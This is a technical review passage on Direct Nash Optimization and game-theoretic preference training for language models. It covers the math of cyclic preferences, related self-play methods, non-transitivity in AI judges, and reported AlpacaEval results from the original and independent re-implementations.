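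Fitting Bradley-Terry to cyclic preferences still produces a ranking. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that, with unlimited data and a separate score for every answer, the fitted model ranks answers by their average win rate against the pool of answers in the comparisons. This average is called the Borda score, after a voting rule. If each answer ties with itself, A scores 0.60, C 0.47 and B 0.43. A student that maximised the fitted reward would always answer A, although the judge prefers C to A.

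The ranking also depends on which answers are in the pool. If the pool held three paraphrases of C, B would come first with 0.54, ahead of A with 0.52 and C with 0.48. Halpern and colleagues consider this a natural weakness for language models, which often produce many versions of the same answer.

### The preference game

At Microsoft, Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Nash Optimization*, dropped the scores and worked with a general preference function, $\mathcal{P}(y\succ y'\mid x)$. This is the probability that the judge prefers answer $y$ to answer $y'$ for prompt $x$. It can take any value between 0 and 1 for each pair, provided that the two answers' chances of winning sum to one. Averaging over prompts and sampled answers gives the win rate of one policy against another:

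$$\mathcal{P}(\pi\succ\pi')=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi'}\big[\mathcal{P}(y\succ y'\mid x)\big]$$

This defines a game in which two players each choose a policy and try to win more than half the comparisons. A Nash equilibrium of the game is a policy with the best possible worst case:

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}\mathcal{P}(\pi\succ\pi'),\qquad \mathcal{P}(\pi^*\succ\pi')\ge\tfrac12\ \text{ for every }\pi'$$

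John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that such a policy exists even when preferences are cyclic, as long as policies can randomize among answers.

In the example, no single answer will do, since each loses to one of the others. A policy that gives A, B and C with probabilities $a$, $b$ and $c$ must win half its comparisons against each answer:

$$\begin{aligned}0.5a+0.1b+0.6c&=0.5\quad\text{(against A)}\\0.9a+0.5b+0.3c&=0.5\quad\text{(against B)}\\0.4a+0.7b+0.5c&=0.5\quad\text{(against C)}\end{aligned}$$

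Since the probabilities also sum to one, the solution is $a=2/7$, $b=1/7$ and $c=4/7$. Each answer's probability is proportional to the margin of preference between the other two. C gets the highest probability because A beats B by so much that a policy must choose C often to avoid losing to A on average.

### From win rates to an update

DNO approaches the equilibrium in rounds. In round $t$, the reward for an answer is its expected win rate against the answers that the current student, $\pi_t$, would write:

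$$r_t(x,y)=\sum_{y'}\pi_t(y'\mid x)\,\mathcal{P}(y\succ y'\mid x)$$

This is a Borda score with the current student's answers as the pool. Unlike a fixed reward, it changes as the student changes. C's score is low while the student often answers B, and higher once the student mostly answers A.

The next policy should beat the current one without moving far from it, so it maximises

$$\mathcal{P}(\pi\succ\pi_t)-\eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_t(\cdot\mid x))\big]$$

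This has the same form as the RLHF goal, with $r_t$ as the reward and the current student as the reference model. It therefore has the same kind of exact solution, called the soft policy iteration update:

$$\pi_{t+1}^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_t(y\mid x)\,e^{r_t(x,y)/\eta}}{Z_t(x)}$$

where $Z_t(x)$ again makes the probabilities sum to one. Rosset and colleagues call $\eta$ the learning rate, but a larger $\eta$ means a smaller step.

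Suppose the student starts by giving each of the three answers a third of the time, and that $\eta=0.5$. The rewards are 0.60 for A, 0.43 for B and 0.47 for C. Multiplying each probability by $e^{r/0.5}$ and rescaling gives a new policy with probabilities of about 0.40 for A, 0.29 for B and 0.31 for C.

Applying this update exactly to a language model would mean adjusting the probability of every possible answer. Reinforcement learning can approximate it, but this requires fresh samples throughout training and a reward that keeps changing. Rosset and colleagues use the rearrangement behind DPO instead. Any policy $\pi$ is the exact update for some reward, namely $\eta\log(\pi/\pi_t)+\eta\log Z_t$, so they train $\pi$ until its implied reward matches $r_t$. Taking the difference between two answers removes $Z_t$. If $h(y)=\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_t(y\mid x)$ is the change in an answer's log-probability,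 the true and implied differences in reward are

$$\Delta^*=r_t(x,y_1)-r_t(x,y_2),\qquad \Delta_\pi=\eta\,\big(h(y_1)-h(y_2)\big)$$

and the loss compares them:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DNO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(\Delta^*)\log\sigma(\Delta_\pi)+\sigma(-\Delta^*)\log\sigma(-\Delta_\pi)\big]$$

The loss is lowest when $\Delta_\pi=\Delta^*$. For A and B in the first round, $\Delta^*$ is 0.17 and the target $\sigma(\Delta^*)$ is 0.54, so the loss is lowest when A is about 1.4 times as probable as B, the same ratio as in the exact update. The two answers can come from any source, so developers can include a stronger model's answers alongside the student's own.

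### Why the guarantee concerns an average

The first update moved the student towards A and away from C, although the equilibrium gives C more than half the probability. If the exact updates continue with the same $\eta$, A's share peaks at about 60% after six updates. By then C is gaining because it beats A, and C overtakes A after ten. B has fallen to 2%, but it will recover once C dominates, because B beats C. The policies circle the equilibrium without settling on it. In this example, the KL divergence from the equilibrium to the current policy never falls, and it rises from 0.143 to 0.154 in the first step.

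The average of the policies behaves better. Each round's reward is the win rate against the current student, so the student's own average reward is 50%. Soft policy iteration is a no-regret update, meaning that with a suitable $\eta$, no fixed policy would have averaged a much higher reward than the student over the same rounds. An opponent's win rate against the average policy equals its average win rate against the individual policies, so no opponent can beat the average policy much more than half the time.

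Under the standard bound for this kind of update, with $n$ possible answers and $T$ rounds, the average policy's win rate against any opponent falls short of 50% by at most $\sqrt{\ln n/(2T)}$, if $\eta$ suits the number of rounds. For three answers and 100 rounds, the shortfall is at most 7.4 percentage points. After three rounds, the usual length of a DNO run, the bound guarantees a win rate of only 7%, and the guarantee is even weaker for a language model, which has far more than three possible answers. Convergence to equilibrium therefore cannot explain improvements that appear within three rounds.

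### Improvement in each round

Another guarantee applies to single rounds and fits practice better. If the student stays as it is, the objective above equals 0.5, because the win rate is 50% and the KL divergence is zero. The exact update maximises the objective, so it must do at least as well:

$$\mathcal{P}(\pi^*_{t+1}\succ\pi_t)\ \ge\ \tfrac12+\eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*_{t+1}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_t(\cdot\mid x))\big]$$

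In the example, the updated policy beats the uniform one 51.1% of the time, above the lower bound of 50.5%.

Rosset and colleagues call this monotonic improvement, but each policy is compared only with the one before it. With cyclic preferences, a student could move from always answering B to always answering A, then C, then B again, and beat its previous policy at every step. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), who independently re-implemented DNO in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, add that the bound does not imply that benchmark scores rise every round or that the student overtakes its teacher.

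The bound also assumes the exact update, whereas training only approximates it. Rosset and colleagues' main theorem limits the error in one round. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\pi_{t+1}(\cdot\mid x),\pi^*_{t+1}(\cdot\mid x)\big)^2\Big]\ \le\ O\!\left(\frac{C_t\,R_{\max}^2\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}\right)$$

$D_{\mathrm{TV}}$, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities the two policies give to the same set of answers. $N$ is the number of training comparisons, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that training could produce. Doubling the data halves the limit on the squared error.

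The theorem assumes realizability, meaning that some setting of the student's weights reproduces the exact update. It also assumes boundedness, meaning that for every answer, the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one stays between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$. Finally, it assumes that the win rates $r_t$ are known.

The remaining term, $C_t$, measures how well the training answers cover those the exact and learned policies would produce. It is the student's average squared error on answers drawn from those policies, divided by its error on the training answers. If the training answers come from models very different from the student, the student can fit them well and still be wrong about its own answers, which makes $C_t$ large. Rosset and colleagues take this as a theoretical argument for sampling training answers from the student itself. They expect errors to simply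 add up over many rounds, but do not prove it.

### SPO, Nash-MD and later methods

DNO builds most directly on Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), which Swamy, Dann and colleagues introduced in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024). SPO uses the same win-rate reward and the same exact update, and its proof supplies DNO's convergence guarantee. In practice, SPO samples several attempts from the current policy, rewards each by the share of the others it beats, and applies ordinary reinforcement learning. Its experiments were on continuous control tasks, where it learned from fewer samples than methods that used a reward model. DNO's main contribution is the regression, which makes the idea practical for language models.

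Munos and colleagues had earlier introduced Nash-MD in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), which changes the game itself. Each player pays a penalty for straying from a fixed reference model:

$$\mathcal{P}_\tau(\pi\succ\pi')=\mathcal{P}(\pi\succ\pi')-\tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

In each round, Nash-MD first blends the student with the reference model to form a policy proportional to $\pi_t^{1-\tau/\eta}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\tau/\eta}$, then computes the rewards and the update from this blend. The constant pull towards the reference reduces the circling, so the latest policy itself converges, with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/T$. The penalised game has only one equilibrium, as *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains.

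The penalty changes the game, and therefore its equilibrium. With $\tau=0.1$ and a reference model that gives A, B and C equally often, the example's equilibrium probabilities move from 0.29, 0.14 and 0.57 to about 0.43, 0.15 and 0.42. C no longer has the highest probability, even though the preferences have not changed. An appendix to *Direct Nash Optimization* describes a version of DNO with the same penalty, but the paper's experiments use the version without it.

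Later methods mostly change the loss or restore the pull towards a reference:

- SPPO, from *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024), keeps the exact update but fits each answer's change in log-probability to its estimated win rate, where DNO fits the difference between two answers. It replaces the costly $\log Z_t$ with a constant. *S-SPPO* (2026) reports that SPPO becomes unstable when the judge declares confident winners between answers that mean the same thing. Its corrected version reached a 47.5% LC win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 with Llama 3 8B.
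- INPO adds a penalty for leaving the reference model to each update, as *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) describes. According to Tsai and colleagues, it reached 42.6% from another Llama 3 8B model, using an open preference model as the judge.
- RSPO adds a similar penalty to SPPO. *RSPO* (2025) argues that SPPO's student can drift far from its starting point over several rounds, into answers that a small preference model judges badly.
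- MPO (magnetic preference optimization) aims to make the latest policy converge in the original game. It also pulls the student towards a reference, but moves the reference from time to time so that the penalty does not permanently shift the equilibrium.

The benchmark scores come from different starting models and judges, so they don't show which method is better. When Tsai and colleagues ran SPPO, the trained model scored below their starting model, but they had tuned only the learning rate and drew no conclusion from the result.

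### Where the practical algorithm leaves the theory

Rosset and colleagues trained a version of DNO that is close to DPO repeated over several rounds. Each round has three steps, all of which depart from the theory: the student generates several answers to each prompt, GPT-4 Turbo scores them alongside one of its own, and DPO trains the student on pairs with a large gap in score.

DPO's loss corresponds to the DNO loss with a target $\sigma(\Delta^*)$ of 1, which means the preferred answer is certain to win. However, win rates lie between 0 and 1, so $\Delta^*$ cannot exceed 1 and the target cannot exceed $\sigma(1)\approx0.73$. Rosset and colleagues raise this limit by multiplying both the rewards and $\eta$ by a constant $c$, which leaves the exact update unchanged. For A and B in the example, whose rewards differ by 0.17, a target of 0.95 would require a $c$ of about 18. But a larger $\eta$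 in the loss weakens the finite-sample guarantee, so they keep only pairs with a large reward gap, which need a smaller $c$.

Nobody has tested whether this works as intended. By this argument, the coefficient in the loss should be fairly large, but Rosset and colleagues used 0.1 or 0.05 and Tsai and colleagues used 0.1, which are ordinary values for DPO. Because a target of 1 is a hard label, training keeps widening the gap, and the size of each step depends heavily on when training stops.

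The scores are also a problem because GPT-4 Turbo rates answers on a six-point scale, and a two-point gap doesn't correspond to any particular win rate. The judge might prefer an answer rated 6 to one rated 4 in 95% of direct comparisons, or in only 60%. Tsai and colleagues describe the filter as an approximation whose validity they have not measured.

Scores for a set of answers cannot form a cycle. The judge scores all the answers to a prompt in one reply, so the training pairs for that prompt in that round always fit a single ranking. The algorithm as written ranks answers by pairwise win rates, which could reveal cycles, but the experiments use the scores. DNO's main theoretical advantage over DPO therefore contributes almost nothing to its published results. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that their own study did not test how the method handles cyclic preferences.

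The convergence guarantee covers the average of all the policies. Deploying that average would require storing every version of the student and picking one at random for each answer. Rosset and colleagues instead return the checkpoint that does best on validation data. Tsai and colleagues never evaluated the average either.

### Cyclic preferences in AI judges

How much this matters depends on how often AI judges produce cycles. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two judges compare answers from groups of three models on AlpacaEval's instructions, running every comparison in both orders. GPT-4 Turbo's preferences were cyclic on 4.0% to 8.5% of instructions, depending on the group, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's on 20.9% to 22.9%. A judge that picked each winner at random would produce cycles 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was close to chance.

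Much of the inconsistency came from position bias. On more than 96% of instructions, swapping the order of the answers changed at least one of GPT-3.5 Turbo's three verdicts. But GPT-4 Turbo produced some cycles even when the order made no difference. It produced the most cycles when the three models being compared were about equally good. The researchers found no cycles in the overall results for twenty models, meaning no case where A beat B, B beat C and C beat A.

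Newer judges still produce cyclic preferences. On long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) found cycles in 4.7% of cases with GPT-4o, 12.2% with Llama 4 and 15.3% with Gemini 2.5. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that having pairwise judges write out their reasoning first made them more accurate but also more cyclic, and Xu, Ruis and colleagues also saw more cycles.

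These cycles may be more than noise around one underlying ranking. A reward model would average out such noise. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this by repeatedly asking seven open models to compare jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. If each item had one score plus independent noise, and A beat B and B beat C, then A should beat C by at least the larger of those two margins. The models broke this rule more often than noise could explain, even when the prompt wording and order were fixed. In one dilemma, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

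Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model holds several consistent rankings and draws on a different one each time, much like a group of voters. A mixture of rankings often predicted the choices better than a single ranking. But the best fit to OLMo 3 7B's choices about city populations used the equivalent of almost five rankings. City populations have a correct order, so at least some of these rankings must reflect gaps in knowledge rather than different values.

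Rubrics with several criteria are another source of cycles, and the one closest to current practice. In *Back to Blackwell*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave a Qwen3-14B judge a checklist for each of 100 prompts, along with answers written by a single model. Cycles became frequent as the number of answers grew, and for some prompts no answer beat all the others. Judging each checklist item separately reduced both problems but did not eliminate them.

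The theory behind DNO also does not hold with separate criteria, because the minimax theorem fails when an opponent can choose which criterion counts. Zhang and colleagues' method, PROSPER, trains the student on its worst criterion for each prompt, against an opponent made as strong as possible subject to a penalty. With GPT-5 mini as the judge, PROSPER raised a seven-billion-parameter model's LC win rate on AlpacaEval from 25.3% to 37.6%. A version with a fixed opponent reached 33.6%, which suggests that the stronger opponent helped. A version that kept the stronger opponent but used one overall judgement reached 38.2%, so separating the criteria did not help on AlpacaEval, though it did on another benchmark, Arena-Hard.

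Cycles are probably a minor problem for DNO itself, because they are most common among answers of similar quality, and DNO's filter discards pairs with similar scores.

### Whose preferences an equilibrium satisfies

Social-choice theorists studied the Nash equilibrium of a preference game long before anyone used it to train a language model. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) identifies this equilibrium with the maximal lottery, a voting rule that Peter Fishburn analysed in 1984. Voters compare the options in pairs, and the winner is drawn at random with the equilibrium probabilities. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), a model trained on evenly cyclic preferences among three colours learned to name each colour about a third of the time.

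The rule can ignore minority preferences, even though it can choose answers at random. If a majority prefers one answer to each of the others, the equilibrium without a penalty gives that answer every time. Liu, Long and colleagues prove that it mixes answers only when no such winner exists, and that it then mixes at least three if there are no ties. They present this mixing as a way to preserve minority preferences, because a winner becomes unlikely under their random-ranking model as the number of answers grows. But on a question with two answers and a 51–49 split, the equilibrium never gives the minority's answer. When it does mix answers, their shares don't measure support. In the three-answer example, C gets twice A's share despite a lower average win rate.

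*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes population-proportional alignment as an alternative, in which the policy reflects how many people hold each preference. This would suit questions of taste or politics better than questions of fact, where the policy would deliberately give some wrong answers to represent a mistaken minority.

Two other arguments for the equilibrium are stronger. First, comparisons record which answer people prefer but not how much they care, so any method that relies on them can favour a mild preference of many people over a strong preference of a few. Halpern and colleagues report that no such method can guarantee a smaller loss of overall welfare from this than Nash-based training does. Second, adding paraphrases of an answer doesn't increase its total share of the equilibrium. Adding two copies of C to the earlier example would split C's share among the three versions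 and leave the shares of A and B unchanged.

An imprecise judge may still lead to the right equilibrium. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) derives the exact condition under which a game still selects the majority winner when its payoffs are distorted preference probabilities. Roughly, it does so if every probability stays on the correct side of one half. When preferences form a cycle, such a distortion can still change the equilibrium. If an overconfident judge turned the example's 90%, 70% and 60% into certainties, the equilibrium would change from 2/7, 1/7 and 4/7 to a third each.

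In RLAIF, however, the preferences usually come from a single judge model. A policy that no other can beat when GPT-4 is the judge may still lose often when its users compare the answers. Small biases matter a great deal because the majority preference decides the outcome. If two answers are equally good and the judge picks the longer one 55% of the time, the equilibrium policy always gives the longer one. Maximising a reward model's score without a KL penalty would do the same, so replacing scores with general preferences offers no protection against a judge's consistent biases.

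## Training experiments with a stronger model as judge

In 2024, Rosset and colleagues tested the practical form of DNO on Orca-2.5, a version of Mistral 7B already trained with SFT. GPT-4 Turbo was both judge and teacher. The researchers split the UltraFeedback prompts into three parts of about 20,000 so that the student trained on new prompts in every round.

### One round of practical DNO

Each round has five steps.

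1. The current student writes five answers to each prompt. GPT-4 Turbo's own answer, the gold response, joins them as a sixth.
2. GPT-4 Turbo reads all six answers in one query and scores each out of six. The first points are for giving a proper answer that is relevant and covers much of the question. The fifth requires the answer to be entirely correct, and the sixth requires it to be concise and expert as well.
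3. Any answer that scores 5 or 6 can be a winner. It forms a pair with every answer at least two points below it, or at least one point below if the student wrote the winner.
4. The researchers mix in old pairs, up to 30% of those from the previous round and 15% from the round before that. This replay is there to keep the student from slipping back into habits that earlier rounds had trained out.
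5. The student trains on the pairs with DPO for at most one pass. Its own weights from the start of the round serve as the reference model.

Suppose the student's answers score 6, 5, 4, 3 and 3, and the gold response scores 5. The student's 6 beats all five other answers, because a student answer needs only a one-point gap to win. Its 5 beats the 4 and both 3s. The gold response needs a two-point gap, so it beats only the 3s. The prompt yields ten pairs: seven between student answers, two that the gold response wins and one that it loses. If student answers also needed a two-point gap, the gold response could hardly ever lose, because GPT-4 Turbo rarely scored its own answers below 5.

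Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), proposed by Chen and colleagues in 2024, uses no judge. It always treats a reference answer as the winner and the student's own answers as losers. Rosset and colleagues ran a version for comparison that used GPT-4 Turbo's answers as the reference. On the prompt above, SPIN would produce five pairs, one of which would push the student away from an answer scored 6 and towards one scored 5. Rosset and colleagues also ran a restricted DNO that kept the judge but used only the pairs the reference answer won.

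### The 2024 results

The table gives scores on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4 Turbo as judge and opponent, and on MT-Bench. Lengths are in characters.

| Training | LC win rate | Raw win rate | Average length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.76% | 6.99% | 1,174 | 6.88 |
| Offline DPO, four passes | 19.49% | 18.22% | 1,884 | 7.38 |
| SPIN, three rounds | 16.18% | 16.13% | 1,922 | 7.55 |
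| Restricted DNO, three rounds | 21.61% | 19.21% | 1,795 | 7.46 |
| DNO's pairs, shuffled into one pass | 18.58% | 18.28% | 1,907 | 7.70 |
| DNO, three rounds | 22.59% | 24.97% | 2,228 | 7.48 |

DNO had the highest win rates, but its lead was much smaller after adjusting for length. It led offline DPO by 6.8 points on raw win rate and 3.1 points on length-controlled (LC) win rate. Its lead over the restricted version shrank from 5.8 points to 1.0. Rosset and colleagues use the raw win rates to argue that a student must be able to learn from pairs in which it beats its teacher, but the LC win rates support this conclusion only weakly.

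The starting model was also easy to improve. It had finished only the first of three SFT passes, and the other two raised its LC win rate to 15.90% without any preference training.

Offline DPO used the answers that came with UltraFeedback, so it differs from DNO in the source of the answers as well as in when they were written. The shuffled run is a cleaner test of training in rounds. It trained the starting model on the pairs from all three rounds of DNO in a single pass, and it scored four LC points lower. Most of those pairs contained answers from later versions of the student, which the starting model would have been unlikely to write.

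SPIN did worst of the preference methods on LC win rate, and there is a theoretical reason to expect a ceiling. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive the policy that minimises the DPO loss when winners and losers come independently from two distributions, $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

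In SPIN, the losers come from the student, which is also the reference model. With $\beta=1$, the losers' distribution and the reference model cancel, leaving $\pi_w$, the teacher's own distribution. Training therefore teaches the student to imitate the teacher, though indirectly. Once the student matches the teacher, the fraction equals one everywhere and training no longer changes the student.

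DNO's student overtook GPT-4 Turbo during training, at least by the judge's scores. The gold responses won half of the new pairs in the first round but lost 64% of them in the third. By then the student's average score had risen from 3.46 to 5.25, above the 4.59 that GPT-4 Turbo, as judge, gave its own answers. But on AlpacaEval, where the same judge compared answers directly instead of scoring them by rubric, the finished student won only a quarter of its comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo. The prompts differed, but so large a gap suggests that the student had learned the rubric better than it had learned to write preferred answers. The judge also lowered its scores for the gold responses from round to round, although GPT-4 Turbo had written them all in advance. It may have scored them relative to the other answers because it saw them side by side.

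### Ten times the prompts

For a larger run, Rosset and colleagues collected 600,000 prompts and trained for six rounds of about 100,000 each. The LC win rates after each round were 8.96%, 14.61%, 21.81%, 22.93%, 32.06% and 33.05%. In the first round, the student's answers more than doubled in length, so its LC win rate fell below its starting point even though its raw win rate rose from 6.99% to 10.67%.

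After three rounds, this student had seen five times as many prompts as the student in the smaller experiment, but its LC win rate was slightly lower. The extra gain came in later rounds. This fits the researchers' suspicion that the number of rounds matters more than the number of prompts in each, though they did not test it properly. More rounds also carry a risk, because a fault in the judge's ratings in one round affects every later round. The only remedy the researchers found was to return to the round where the fault began.

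On AlpacaEval, the student's length-controlled win rate rose from 10.8% to 33.1%, and its raw win rate rose from 7.0% to 34.4%. The paper's abstract reports an improvement from 7% to 33%, which compares the raw starting rate with the final length-controlled one. That final length-controlled rate was the best result at the time for a model of this size. On MT-Bench, the student's score peaked at 7.42 after two rounds and finished at 6.97, almost where it had started. MT-Bench has only 80 questions, so its scores are noisy, but they don't show the large improvement seen on AlpacaEval.

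### Longer answers and weaker arithmetic

The student's average answer on the training prompts grew from 162 words to 671 after one round of the smaller experiment, then fell to 361 after the second. One published example is a question about when the Earth will run out of fresh water. The starting model replied with a paragraph about the water cycle. After one round, the student gave a summary, a separate conclusion, a list of references and four notes about the limits of its answer. Rosset and colleagues describe the jump in length as computation wasted on a spurious signal. The jump occurred even though the judge's rubric included an instruction to reward concise answers, so this kind of instruction is not enough to control length.

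DNO's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, fell from 0.635 to 0.572 in the first round and to 0.542 by the third. SPIN's student fell further, to 0.448. DNO's average across the six-test suite rose despite this loss because its scores on the other five tests went up. Two-thirds of DNO's drop on GSM8K came in the first round, which also lengthened the answers most. A change of style may therefore explain part of the drop, but the researchers did not investigate the cause.

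The loss also occurs with other training methods. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on chat prompts, with a reward model choosing the winners. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. When they trained on both chat prompts and mathematics problems, with a program checking the mathematics, accuracy rose to 57.3%, and the model did at least as well on AlpacaEval as the one trained only on chat. In subjects where answers can be checked, developers who use preference training on a small model can probably avoid the loss by adding problems from those subjects.

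### An independent re-implementation

Tsai and colleagues at Synopsys, a chip-design software company, published the first outside re-implementation of practical DNO in November 2026, based on runs they made in 2024. They used GPT-4o as both judge and teacher, and trained two students, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1. To save memory, they updated only a small set of added weights. They also allowed the one-point margin only where a student answer beat the gold response, so the example prompt above would give eight pairs instead of ten.

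GPT-4o was also the opponent and the judge on AlpacaEval, so the scores below can't be compared with those from 2024 or with the public leaderboard.

| | Llama LC | Llama raw | Llama length | Mistral LC | Mistral raw | Mistral length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 31.7% | 35.5% | 2,237 | 6.8% | 5.5% | 1,375 |
| Round 1 | 39.0% | 43.0% | 3,281 | 9.9% | 10.6% | 2,424 |
| Round 2 | 41.6% | 44.7% | 3,626 | 13.6% | 13.5% | 5,365 |
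| Round 3 | 45.3% | 48.3% | 3,786 | 18.4% | 18.5% | 7,506 |

The steady rise with two new students and a new judge shows that the original result did not depend on Orca-2.5 or GPT-4 Turbo. Offline DPO reached only 37.0% for Llama and 7.1% for Mistral. However, the offline runs learned from UltraFeedback's answers, many of them written by weak models from 2023, while DNO had a new GPT-4o answer to every prompt. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that they lack a control that runs offline DPO on the pairs from DNO's first round with the same number of updates. Without it, it is unclear how much of DNO's lead came from sampling again in each round and how much came from better training answers.

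The trained Llama model also scored above Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which reached 41.4%. This is less impressive than it sounds because, as Tsai and colleagues point out, a Llama 3 8B model trained with SimPO, another preference method, had also overtaken its 70B sibling on the public leaderboard, by 44.7% to 34.4%. GPT-4o also judged direct comparisons between the trained 8B model's answers and its own, and the 8B model won 388, lost 416 and tied one. This near-tie with a much stronger model is better evidence of what GPT-4o prefers in a chat answer than of the 8B model's general ability.

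Mistral's answers grew to more than five times their original length and became longer than those of its teacher, GPT-4o. On the first round's training prompts, Mistral's answers averaged 806 characters and GPT-4o's 1,148. At the start of the second round, Mistral's averaged 2,049 and GPT-4o's 1,253. The formula from Pan and colleagues offers one explanation. With $\beta=0.1$, the exponent is ten, so if some kind of answer is twice as common among winners as among losers, the ideal update multiplies its weight by 1,024 before rescaling. Training stops long before that point, but it moves the model in the same direction, so it is likely to exaggerate any difference in length between winners and losers.

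A second Mistral run gives only weak evidence of how much length contributed to the score, because the two runs had different starting points. The second run began with extra SFT, and after three rounds of DNO its answers averaged only 2,030 characters. Its LC win rate rose to 12.6%, a gain about half that of the run with the very long answers.

Tsai and colleagues then replaced GPT-4o as the training judge with a larger open-weight model from each student's own family. Llama 3.1 70B rated answers for the Llama student, which reached an LC win rate of 40.1%, or 62% of the gain it made with GPT-4o as judge. Mistral Large rated answers for the Mistral student, which reached 16.3%, or 82% of the gain. On raw win rate, both students kept about 94% of the gain. The Mistral student made all of its progress in the first round, when its answers grew to an average of 8,264 characters.

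These runs show that an open model can do the rating, but not that the whole recipe works without a proprietary model, because the researchers did not record which model wrote the gold responses. The gap in LC win rate may have arisen because Llama 3.1 70B's ratings are less accurate than GPT-4o's, or because GPT-4o, which also judged the benchmark, favoured the student it had helped to train.

### Which parts of the recipe matter

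Ablations remove or change one part of a method at a time. Tsai and colleagues ran their ablations on the Llama student, in a separate configuration from the main run. They again measured win rates against GPT-4o.

| Version | LC win rate | Raw win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full procedure, five student answers | 43.9% | 41.8% | 5,324 |
| No gold responses | 37.0% | 40.9% | 2,648 |
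| Gold response always wins, as in SPIN | 35.2% | 42.0% | 3,207 |
| Only pairs the gold response wins | 38.0% | 38.6% | 4,802 |
| No replay | 35.0% | 41.6% | 2,489 |
| One student answer per prompt | 44.9% | 39.7% | 3,251 |
| Three student answers per prompt | 46.0% | 41.4% | 2,700 |
| Seven student answers per prompt | 44.2% | 38.8% | 3,116 |

Removing the gold responses, removing replay or narrowing the pair rule each lowered the LC win rate by between 6 and 10 points. The run without replay started from a different checkpoint, so its 9.9-point drop is measured against a matching run. The number of student answers per prompt made little difference. With one answer per prompt, every pair compared the student's answer with GPT-4o's, and training on 6,733 such pairs worked as well as training on the full procedure's 68,524 pairs.

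The size of the rating margin also mattered little. In a separate series of runs, Tsai and colleagues raised the margin from one point to five, which cut the number of pairs from 148,764 to 1,815, but the LC win rate stayed between 36.6% and 39.0%. The winners' average rating stayed at about 5.8 to 6.0, while the losers' average fell from 3.7 to 0.9. This is consistent with Pan and colleagues' experiments, in which better winners consistently improved the student and changing the quality of the losers had little effect. In 2024, Rosset and colleagues had found some benefit from a margin. With offline DPO, 42,000 clearly separated pairs gave a raw win rate of 11.6%, against 9.6% for all 63,000, though this difference is small on 805 instructions.

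The larger effects in the table look less solid when compared with the raw win rates. The raw win rate stayed within a point of the full procedure's without gold responses, with the gold response always winning, or without replay, so almost all of the apparent loss comes from the length adjustment. The run with three student answers and the run without gold responses had raw win rates half a point apart and answers of nearly the same average length, yet their LC win rates differ by nine points. This can happen because the regression estimates a separate effect of length for each model. But nobody has checked the adjustment against human judgements for models like these, some of which write answers of 5,000 characters.

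The results also call for caution because each comes from a single training run, and similar runs scored differently. The main run and the full procedure in the table are both complete versions of DNO for the same student, yet their raw win rates differ by 6.5 points. A run in the margin series with the standard two-point margin scored six LC points below the full procedure, but it used different scripts and a cap on training steps, so chance is not the only possible cause. Implementation details evidently matter as much as some of the ablated parts. Changing the learning rate shifted win rates by 5 to 10 points, and the researchers may have chosen the rate using the same benchmark they report.

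The finding about rules for choosing training pairs has the best support, because two groups obtained it with different student models and judges. Rosset and colleagues and Tsai and colleagues both found that the length-controlled win rate was lowest when the gold response was always treated as the winner, higher when they used only the pairs it actually won, and highest when they used all pairs.

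### One model in four roles

In the main runs by Tsai and colleagues, GPT-4o wrote the gold responses, rated the training answers, supplied the opposing answers on the benchmark and judged the comparisons. GPT-4 Turbo had the same four roles in 2024. With this setup, a student model can score higher by becoming more like the judge, without giving better answers. This effect is known as preference leakage.

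The problem affects some comparisons more than others. DNO, SPIN and restricted DNO all learned from the same teacher's text, so a judge's bias toward that text should raise all three scores, which makes the differences between them easier to trust. The bias does not cancel out in the measured gain from the starting model to the finished student, or in the ablation of the gold responses, which also removes GPT-4o's writing from the training data. The ablation's loss of seven LC points is what one would expect whether gold responses teach the student to answer better or to sound like GPT-4o.

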